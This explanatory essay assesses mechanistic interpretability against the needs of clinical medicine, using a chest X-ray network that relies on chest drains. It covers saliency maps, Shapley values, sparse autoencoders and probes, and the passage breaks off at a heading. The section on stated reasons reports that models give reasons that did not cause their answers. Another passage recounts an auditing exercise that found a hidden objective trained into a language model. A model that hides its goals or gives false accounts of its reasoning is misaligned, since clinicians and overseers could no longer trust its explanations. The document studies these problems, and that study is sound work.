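# Mechanistic interpretability as explanation: how to judge it, and whether it meets the demands of clinical ethics

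## What is opaque about a neural network, and what a mechanism is

Mechanistic interpretability studies the parts inside a trained neural network and how they interact, in order to explain what the network does. It is a branch of explainable AI (XAI). Most XAI methods make a network's outputs easier to understand without describing the process that produces them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effort back at least to the 1980s, when researchers examined how small networks spread a concept over many units. It places the foundations of the modern field in studies of image networks in the online publication *Distill*. Researchers have since extended the work to language models.

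A network that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays can score well partly because it detects the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Its results look good on average but are worst for untreated patients. An explanation of how a particular network works would show whether it does this. To find that out, one needs some idea of what a network consists of, what about it is hidden, and what would count as showing how it works.

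### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For a chest X-ray, the input is the brightness of each pixel and the output is a score for each disease that the network covers. Between the two lie layers, each made up of simple units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum:

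*a* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. The function *g* often just replaces negative sums with zero. The result, *a*, is the unit's activation for that image. The activations of a layer form a vector, which is the input to the next layer, and so on up to the final scores. After training, the weights stay the same for every patient, but the activations change with every image.

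A training program sets the weights. Engineers fix the number of layers, the connections between them and the function *g*, and they usually start with random weights. The program then runs labelled images through the network in small batches, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. People therefore specify how a model learns and not what it learns, as Barez and colleagues put it. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, likewise distinguish the architecture that programmers design beforehand from the structure that emerges in training, and they want the learned structure explained.

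A trained network's weights are numbers in a file that anyone with access can read. Suppose an engineer finds that the weight between two units in neighbouring layers is 0.037. She knows how strongly the earlier unit acts on the later one. But she doesn't know what in an X-ray activates the earlier unit, since that depends on all the weights before it, or what the later unit contributes to the score, since that depends on all the weights after it. Given enough time, she could calculate the score for any image by hand and still not know whether a drain in the image had raised the score.

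The difficulty is older than deep learning. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer good enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. The tape would cover every molecule, but a person interested in turbulence needs a description at another level, and the tape would not show which level that is.

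### Opacity

It is not obvious why people call neural networks opaque when their weights can be read. In *AI3SD Video*, a talk on neural networks and explanatory opacity in the University of Southampton's repository, the speaker argues that designers often accept that the systems they build are inexplicable, despite having complete access to the mechanisms, training data and training algorithm.

Humphreys' definition of opacity resolves much of the puzzle. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, in which the steps between the model and the result are too many and too fast for any person or group to follow. Kästner and Crook apply the definition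 to AI and add that which elements are relevant depends on the person's interests. On this account, a system is opaque to a person who does not know all the facts about it that matter for their purposes.

On this definition, the same network can be opaque to one person and clear enough to another. A technician fitting the model onto a hospital server needs to know its size and input format, and can find out both. A radiologist may want to know whether this patient's score reflects the lung or the tube, and she wouldn't learn this from the published weights. She also wouldn't need an account of all the weights if someone could establish that one fact.

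Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts of this kind place the source of opacity in the person, whether in too little skill, poor practice, or the limits of human nature. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limitations. He may be right about the source, and a definition in terms of purposes can accommodate his point because it specifies what the person lacks and leaves the cause open.

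*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity, following Anders Søgaard. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity when they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Inference opacity comes from size, because a person cannot hold millions of weights in mind. Even a list of plain if-then rules would be opaque if it ran to a million lines. Training opacity arises because learning is sensitive to small changes in the data or its order. Solving one problem need not solve the other. For example, the radiologist could not learn from a complete record of the training run what the finished network responds to. Mechanistic interpretability deals mainly with inference opacity, though some researchers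 also study how structure forms during training.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse, partly or wholly. It can kill if nobody recognises it in time. According to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025), it typically appears on a frontal X-ray as a sharply bounded black region along the edge of the lung, without blood vessel markings. A common treatment is to insert a drain, which shows up on later X-rays.

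*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) made the case well known. Hidden stratification means that a single label, such as "pneumothorax", covers groups of cases that differ in clinically important ways and that nobody has labelled separately. The team used a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions, and a DenseNet-121 network that another researcher had trained on it to reproduce a widely cited result. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. He then marked which test images showed a drain.

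The usual measure of accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with the published result, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, these easier, already treated cases dominated the average. A hospital that bought the model because of its overall AUC would have got a much weaker tool for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

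Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, attribute the shortcut to the strong correlation between drains and pneumothorax in the public collections and to the lack of a separate label for drains. This explanation partly answers training opacity without requiring knowledge of how any single image changed the weights. It also suggests a remedy, which is to label drains separately. Seah and colleagues tested a commercial model whose developers had trained it to detect 124 separate findings, including drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall, and its result in the drain-free group was no worse by the margin of 0.05 that they had set in advance. The evidence is limited because the corresponding author worked for the vendor, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and only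 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain. Still, it is enough to show that the 2019 figures describe one model and do not apply to every network that reads X-rays.

Researchers still use the case as a test. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for instance, describes experiments on training sets built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain.

Later measurements also show how hard the effect is to measure from outside. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a medical model that learned from images and reports. They found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of only 0.028. This small gap does not rule out reliance on drains. Their test set also divides the images without pneumothorax by drain, and if each group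 is ranked only within itself, a network that detected only drains would do no better than chance in either group and show no gap. The drain labels were also unreliable, since three of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but had a drain in them.

The larger gap reported in 2019 is also ambiguous. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better performance on cases with drains because such cases were more common, drains are easy to see, and the labels for these scans were more reliable. A network takes the shortcut only if it responds to the drain itself, and accuracy figures cannot separate this from the effect of better labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also grouped the pneumothorax images by the activations near the network's output, and found drains in 84% of a group with few errors and 17% of a group with many. The activations therefore differ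 between cases with and without drains, but we would need to study the mechanism to learn whether the drain causes that difference and whether the score depends on it.

### Mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities, organised in a certain way, produce a phenomenon. In the heart, for example, the phenomenon is that blood moves through the body in one direction. The parts include the four chambers, the valves and the tissue that sets the rhythm. Their activities are contracting, opening and closing, and conducting electrical signals. These parts pump blood only when they are organised in the right way, in both space and time. The valves sit where blood would otherwise flow back, and the upper chambers contract before the lower ones.

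A mechanistic explanation has to start with the phenomenon, because the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. An explanation of the sound has to include the closing of the valves but can leave out much that matters for pumping. Similarly, "how the X-ray network works" is too vague to explain. A rise in the pneumothorax score when a drain is present is a phenomenon that can be explained, provided that the score does rise.

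Kästner and Crook propose studying complex networks much as biologists study organisms, by looking for the organised activities of the components that matter to a function. A component can be a single unit, a group of connected units, or a pattern spread over many units. This also answers the Southampton puzzle. Designers have the weights and the architecture but still have to find out which parts do what, as would an anatomist who had a complete chemical analysis of a heart. For the drain, a mechanistic account would have to identify the activations that register the tube, show how later layers use them, and show that they raise the pneumothorax score. Philosophical theories of explanation differ on whether an account of this form is a good scientific explanation.

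### Three questions for a judge

Anyone who has to assess such an account should keep three questions apart:

1. Is the account true of the model?
2. Does it explain the behaviour?
3. Does it give this person what he or she is owed?

Suppose an engineer reports that a group of units detects drains and raises the pneumothorax score. The report may fit everything known about the training data and still be false of this network. If she switches those units off and the score does not change, something else is raising it.

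However, a description can be true of a model without explaining it. The full list of weights is accurate but doesn't show what matters. The statement that the score tends to be higher when a drain is present is also true, but it only repeats the pattern to be explained.

A true and explanatory account of a model may still not give a particular person what they need. Hatherley and colleagues report the objection that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the user ought to accept it. A radiologist deciding whether to treat needs a reason that justifies the decision, such as a visible lung edge with no vessel markings beyond it. A description of the units that caused the model's score does not by itself provide one. A patient whose collapsed lung the model missed may want to know who checked the model on untreated cases. Medicine demands explanations for several reasons,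 and some of these demands may not require a mechanism. Hatherley and colleagues note, for example, that information about a system's reliability can help a clinician justify accepting or overriding its output.

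## Choose the kind of explanation that fits the question

A person who asks why a network flagged an X-ray may want to know which part of the image mattered, what would have changed the result, or how the network arrived at its score. Different methods answer these questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, separate "why" questions about a system's outputs from "how" questions about its internal workings. They also distinguish local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which cover the model's overall behaviour. For a network that scores chest X-rays for pneumothorax, the main kinds of explanation answer these questions:

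| Kind of explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | To which pixels of this image is the score most sensitive? |
| Local surrogate (LIME) | Which regions raise or lower the score, according to a simple model fitted around this image? |
| Shapley values | How much of this score should we credit to each finding? |
| Counterfactual | What change to this image would have changed the result? |
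| Directly readable model | What rule does the model apply to every patient? |
| Stated reasons | What reasons does a language model write for its answer? |
| Mechanistic account | Which parts inside the network produce the score, and how do they work together? |

### Saliency maps and local surrogates

A saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the colour is concentrated over the chest drain, a radiologist has reason to suspect that the network uses it. However, the drain often lies close to the edge of the collapsed lung, so one bright patch may cover both. The map also doesn't show what the later layers do with the pixels it highlights.

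Barez and colleagues report further problems with attribution methods, which include saliency maps. Different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some give much the same explanation whatever the network's weights are, so they can't show what the network has learned.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, explains a network's score without looking inside the network. It hides various parts of the image, records the score for each altered version, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients of this weighted sum, the surrogate, show how much each region seems to add to the score. Kästner and Crook note that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. A large coefficient for the region containing the drain would be a useful warning. But the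 coefficients describe the surrogate, which may be simpler than the network in the respect that matters. Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend post hoc explanations for medical use.

### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Suppose a network's score depends on two findings, a visible lung edge and a drain. The score is 0.1 with neither finding, 0.3 with the lung edge alone, 0.2 with the drain alone, and 0.8 with both. How much of the 0.8 we attribute to the drain depends on the order in which we add the findings. Adding the drain first raises the score by 0.1, but adding it after the lung edge raises the score by 0.5.

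Shapley values, which come from Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory on dividing a group's winnings among its members, settle this by averaging over every order in which the findings could be added. Let *N* be the set of all *n* findings, and let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the findings in the group *S* are present. The value for finding *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

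where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two findings, each order has a weight of one half:

φ_A = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4

φ_B = ½ (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3

The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the actual score and the score with neither finding. Shapley values always add up in this way, so none of that difference is left out or counted twice. But they don't show that 0.4 of the score appears only when both findings are present. A LIME surrogate has the same weakness. If we fit a weighted sum to the four cases and count them equally, its coefficients are also 0.4 and 0.3, and it predicts 0.4 for the lung edge alone, where the network gives 0.3.

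With a real X-ray, the analyst also has to decide what "without the drain" means. They could cover the drain with a grey patch or paint in plausible lung tissue, and the network may score the two images differently. The Shapley values would then differ for the same network and patient.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the result. If the hospital flags every score above 0.5, the network would not have flagged this patient without the drain, because the score would have been 0.3. An auditor looking for the shortcut learns more from this than from a credit of 0.3. Removing the lung edge would also have prevented the flag, so this is not the only true counterfactual. Kästner and Crook value counterfactuals chiefly because people affected by automated decisions can learn from them what would have brought the outcome they wanted. That reason applies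 well to someone refused a loan, but less to a patient with a collapsed lung, who can't use the information to get a better diagnosis.

### The same attribution from different networks

Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals depend only on the scores a network gives to different inputs. They therefore can't distinguish two networks that compute the same scores in different ways.

Write A = 1 when the lung edge is visible and A = 0 when it is not, and treat the drain, B, in the same way. One network has a hidden unit that is active only when both findings are present:

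*h* = max(0, A + B − 1), score = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4*h*

Another has a hidden unit that is active only when there is a lung edge and no drain, and this unit lowers the score:

*k* = max(0, A − B), score = 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.1B − 0.4*k*

Both networks give 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 for the four cases, so the lung edge receives 0.4 and the drain 0.3 in each. An engineer can't tell from these attributions which network she has, but the two respond differently to a repair. Both give untreated patients, who have a lung edge and no drain, a low score of 0.3. If she switches off the hidden unit in the second network, their score rises to 0.7 and the other three scores stay the same. If she switches off the hidden unit in the first network, their score stays at 0.3 and the score for patients with both findings falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

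These two networks agree on every possible input, but real networks may agree only on the images tested. Barez and colleagues point out that models with the same measured behaviour can differ greatly inside, with one relying on features that generalise and another on a shortcut. The difference may not show until the model is used at a hospital where fewer patients have already had treatment.

### Models that can be read directly

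One way to avoid the problem is to use a model whose workings are clear from the start, such as a decision tree or a short scoring rule. If the rule flags a patient when a lung edge is visible with no vessel markings beyond it, anyone can see that it doesn't use the drain. But such a rule needs findings like these as input, and an X-ray provides only pixels.

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "lung edge" and "drain", and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist can see how much the "drain" score affects the diagnosis and can correct a score that the network has got wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy suffers when the list omits something the task requires. Newer versions let extra information through to recover the accuracy, but people can't readily interpret that information. The step from pixels to concepts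 also stays opaque. A network could score "lung edge" highly because it detects a drain, and the error would carry through to the diagnosis.

### A language model's stated reasons

The network in the 2019 drain study produces only scores. Newer systems can also write out reasons for a diagnosis, because they combine image processing with a language model, a network that learns to continue text. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) presents a system that learned to write like a radiologist working through an image. When expert radiologists tried it, the full reasoning increased their confidence, helped them check for errors and reduced the time they took to finalise reports.

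Greater confidence is a benefit only if the text warrants it. Such a system could write that it sees a lung edge with no vessel markings beyond it when its answer actually depended on the drain. If the lung edge was there, the radiologist would have a good reason to accept the diagnosis but a false account of how the model reached it, and she would not expect the model to fail on the next patient without a drain.

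Grading the quality of the reasoning does not detect this. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses and written reasoning of ten models across 3,033 case-model pairs. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85, which does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the study concludes that it does. Reasoning scored well if it referred to the relevant patient data and closely matched the reasoning of an expert panel, so a model that reached its diagnosis by a shortcut and then wrote a textbook justification would do well on both scores. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues for a separate measure of faithfulness because reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer.

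Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Training method and model family predicted this share better than size did. The results also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points, which is enough to make models with similar results hard to compare.

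Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short text has to omit most of what happens in a network, so leaving out the hint doesn't prove the rest is false. In their experiments on three small language models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of cases unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the text had mattered even though it did not mention the hint.

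They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases, while the other two did so in less than 50%. When the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission and falsehood are different faults, but the omission itself may be harmful for the radiologist, because the text leaves out the influence she needs to know about. She will also usually read one explanation, not sixteen. A chest drain is arguably more like the black squares than the professor, since it is a pattern that goes with the right answer rather than an opinion somebody has offered. If so, stated reasons are least likely to reveal this kind of shortcut.

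In medicine, models also often cite clinical concepts that did not affect their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19.2% of the symptoms models cited had driven their answers. The share was highest for anatomical concepts, at 31.8%. In one case, a model cited both heart anomalies and the mother's substance use, but only the heart anomalies had affected the answer.

Low rates like these do not always mean that a model has invented its reasons. *A rubric landscape* describes a test in which Afolabi and colleagues delete one reasoning step at a time and count a step as a cause only if the model's answer changes. When two findings are each enough for a diagnosis, deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so such a test counts neither as a cause.

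With X-rays, researchers can alter the image as well as the text. *CheXthought* (2026) describes tests on 300 chest radiographs in which models receive a blurred image, an image with a region covered, or no image. Any disease a model reports without an image must be made up. To test for the shortcut, researchers could cover the drain and leave the lung edge visible. If the diagnosis changes and the model's stated reasons had mentioned only the lung, those reasons left out something that affected the diagnosis.

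A model's stated reasons are therefore best used as hypotheses about how it works. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder, 2026) treats them that way because a language model has no direct access to its own computations, and because researchers have found a model describing one method of addition while using another.

### One case at a time, or the whole system

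Researchers usually choose among these methods to suit the person and the question, a strategy Kästner and Crook call divide and conquer. They accept that it works for narrow questions, but object that the results don't add up to an understanding of how the whole system works, which people need to anticipate its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Testing can't provide that understanding either, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to work out the system's functional organisation, as biologists do with an organism.

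Kästner and Crook illustrate the point with CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. A saliency map could highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it more than on the fruit. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew this, they could predict that written labels would mislead the model in other images too.

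The holistic account that Kästner and Crook want differs from what the XAI literature calls a global explanation. A partial dependence plot, for instance, is global because it shows how a model's output changes on average as one feature varies. Plotting the pneumothorax score against the presence of a drain across thousands of patients would not show how the network produces the effect.

The CLIP case shows convincingly that looking inside a model can explain a failure that the other methods only locate. It gives less support to the demand for an account of the whole model, since the researchers needed to find only one kind of unit and nobody had a complete description of CLIP. Some hidden failures can also be found without looking inside, as when the radiologist in the drain study found the problem by reading through the network's errors. Kästner and Crook admit that their approach may take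 much more time and labour, so it makes sense to begin with the less demanding methods and look inside the model when their results leave an important question unanswered.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

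A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the software around it. A hospital's system might also crop each image and apply a threshold to the network's score. Either step could make the system miss a collapsed lung, and an explanation of the network would leave out that cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat reading a chain of thought as explaining the system, because the network and the procedure that chooses each next word produce the text together.

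An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, such as a pattern of activations that registers the drain. The coefficients of a LIME surrogate would not qualify, however useful they are, because they exist only in the surrogate.

A causal-mechanistic explanation must follow the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations based on a correlation, a purpose or a general law. For example, saying that a group of units is there to detect tubes gives only a purpose.

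Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show that it is wrong, such as the score staying the same when the supposed drain units are turned off.

The definition is clear, but it doesn't match how people use the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, had already found four uses. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense covers any research that describes a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural. The word may refer to the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about the dangers of AI, or to all interpretability research.

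Their history of the term explains some of the confusion. Chris Olah, who led the early work on image networks, coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. When he and others from that work turned to language models in 2021, an older community was already studying the insides of such models with similar methods. Many in that community later adopted the label too, partly because it attracted students and funding. Meanwhile, gradient-based attribution, the technique behind saliency maps, returned as one of the field's own tools.

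A strict definition also excludes much respected work. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that if a mechanistic explanation has to cover the entire path from input to output, most early research in the field would not qualify, because it describes only one part of the path. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for a chain without gaps raises the same problem. It makes more sense to treat the complete chain as the goal and ask how much of it the researchers have established in each study.

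Probing shows how little the label "mechanistic" reveals about what a method explains. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the presence of a drain, from a network's activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing is much older than the mechanistic movement, though people now often count it as a mechanistic method. If a probe detects drains accurately, the activations contain information about drains, but the network may not use that information to compute its score. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only when researchers then intervene on what the probe has found. In the X-ray network, researchers would have to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the pneumothorax score changed.

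## Find the parts and establish what they represent

A probe can find only a property that somebody has already thought of. Before the radiologist in the 2019 study noticed the drains, nobody had a reason to train a probe for them. To discover what a network has learned, researchers need a way to divide its activations into parts without choosing the parts in advance. They then have to establish what each part represents, which takes more than naming it.

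### Why single units make poor parts

The obvious parts to start with are the units, also called neurons. Some have a clear role. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the units of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

Many other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image network InceptionV1, for instance, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit in the X-ray network responded to both drains and necklaces, its activation would not show which one was in the image. Switching it off would also disturb the network's handling of both.

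Networks also spread single concepts over many units. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives "heart failure" and "anxiety" as examples of concepts that no single unit of a language model represents. A better candidate for a part is therefore a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across all the units of a layer.

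### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition would explain why units are polysemantic. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store a third feature if it lets the directions overlap. Take a layer whose two activations can be negative as well as positive, and three findings whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

drain = (1, 0)

lung edge = (−0.5, 0.87)

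pacemaker = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of two directions measures their overlap. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each pair here has a dot product of −0.5, and it would be 0 if the two directions were at right angles. The layer's activation is the sum of the directions for whatever the image contains. A later layer can detect a finding by taking the dot product of the activation with that finding's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

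| Findings in the image | Activation | Drain reading | Lung edge reading | Pacemaker reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drain and lung edge | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the image contains one finding, the overlap lowers the other two readings to −0.5, which becomes zero, so the result is correct. When it contains a drain and a lung edge, each halves the other's reading. When it contains all three findings, the directions cancel, and the layer is in the same state as for an image with none of them.

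The units themselves are hard to interpret in this arrangement because the first unit, for example, has an activation of −0.5 for either a lung edge alone or a pacemaker alone.

Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, meaning few are active at once. It works much better in larger layers. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.03, so a layer can hold many more features than it has units with little interference between any two.

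### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features in this way, researchers should be able to recover them from its activations. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this: the network computes features of its input, each feature has a single direction, the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, and only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a set of directions, usually called a dictionary, that fits these assumptions.

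They begin by running many inputs through the original network and recording the activation vector *x* at one chosen layer. The SAE's encoder turns each *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*:

*f* = max(0, *W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the two *W*'s and *b*'s to make a loss as small as possible, while the original network stays as it was:

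*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Li and colleagues write the penalty as a count of the active features, which is what researchers want to keep low. But a count changes in jumps, so training by small adjustments can't minimise it directly, and the classic SAE penalises total strength instead.

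In the drain and lung edge example above, suppose the dictionary already contains the three correct directions at length 1, both constants are zero and λ is 0.1. For the activation (0.5, 0.87), strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for drain, lung edge and pacemaker give a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.2. Strengths of 2, 2 and 1 also give a perfect reconstruction, because the three directions cancel, but the loss is 0.5. The penalty thus favours the answer with fewer features. It also pulls the strengths slightly below their correct values, since 0.9, 0.9 and 0 reduce the loss to 0.19. If λ were 1, the loss would be lowest with all three strengths at zero, which would wrongly indicate that the image contains none of these features.

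Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and treats the feature as inactive below it. Metzger and colleagues also describe SAEs trained to preserve the original network's output when *x̂* replaces *x*, which prioritizes features that affect that output.

The inventory of features depends on the analyst's choice of layer, data, dictionary size, kind of SAE and degree of sparsity. Li and colleagues, for example, used an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. The SAE had about 16,000 features, of which 41 were active on average. To study which features occur together, they counted a feature only if its strength exceeded 1.

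According to Metzger and colleagues, researchers usually train several SAEs and compare them on how well they preserve the model's predictions, how many features never activate, and how easy the features are to interpret. Each layer needs its own SAE. They estimate that training one on a language model costs about $1,000 to $4,000, and that a search over several sizes and sparsity levels can easily exceed $10,000.

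SAE features tend to be easier to interpret than units because they activate in more consistent contexts. They have also helped researchers find something they did not already know. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams had to identify a hidden objective that others had trained into a language model. One team soon found it by looking at which SAE features activated when they prompted the model towards worrying behaviour, and then at the training examples that activated those features.

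### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

Enlarging the dictionary often splits one feature into several. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of different sizes on the same small language model. The SAE with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of characters. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, one mainly for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encoded ordinary text.

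Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that splitting counts against SAEs only if a network has one true set of features, which they see no reason to assume. Both dictionaries may be useful for different purposes. Splitting can still mislead an analyst who does not know about it. If she switches off one of three drain features and the pneumothorax score hardly changes, she may wrongly conclude that the network ignores drains.

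Absorption is more troublesome because it leaves a gap in a feature that otherwise looks reliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found features that seemed to respond to words beginning with a certain letter but did not activate on particular words. A feature for words beginning with S, for example, did not activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word activated in its place.

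The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose an X-ray network has one direction for tubes in general and another, at right angles to it, for what distinguishes a chest drain. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both at strength 1 to represent a chest drain, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that combines the two directions could reproduce the same activation at a strength of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore tends to learn the combined feature, and its "tube" feature stops responding to chest drains. An analyst who tested the "tube" feature only on breathing tubes and feeding tubes could conclude that it detects all tubes and miss its failure on chest drains, the one kind that matters for pneumothorax.

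Changing only the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights, also changes the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with the classic penalty were more stable than TopK ones. If one dictionary contains no drain feature, another might, so the absence is weak evidence about what the network represents.

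In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features are useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A simple linear probe on the language model's whole activation was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

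This is strong evidence against using SAEs to monitor for a property that people can already label. If a hospital has X-rays marked for drains, it should train a probe. The comparison matters less for discovery, since a probe for harmful intent requires examples of harmful intent, and the teams looking for the hidden objective had no examples of it. But it suggests that the dictionaries lose or scatter information present in the activations, so even for discovery they give an incomplete list of candidates.

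### Naming a feature

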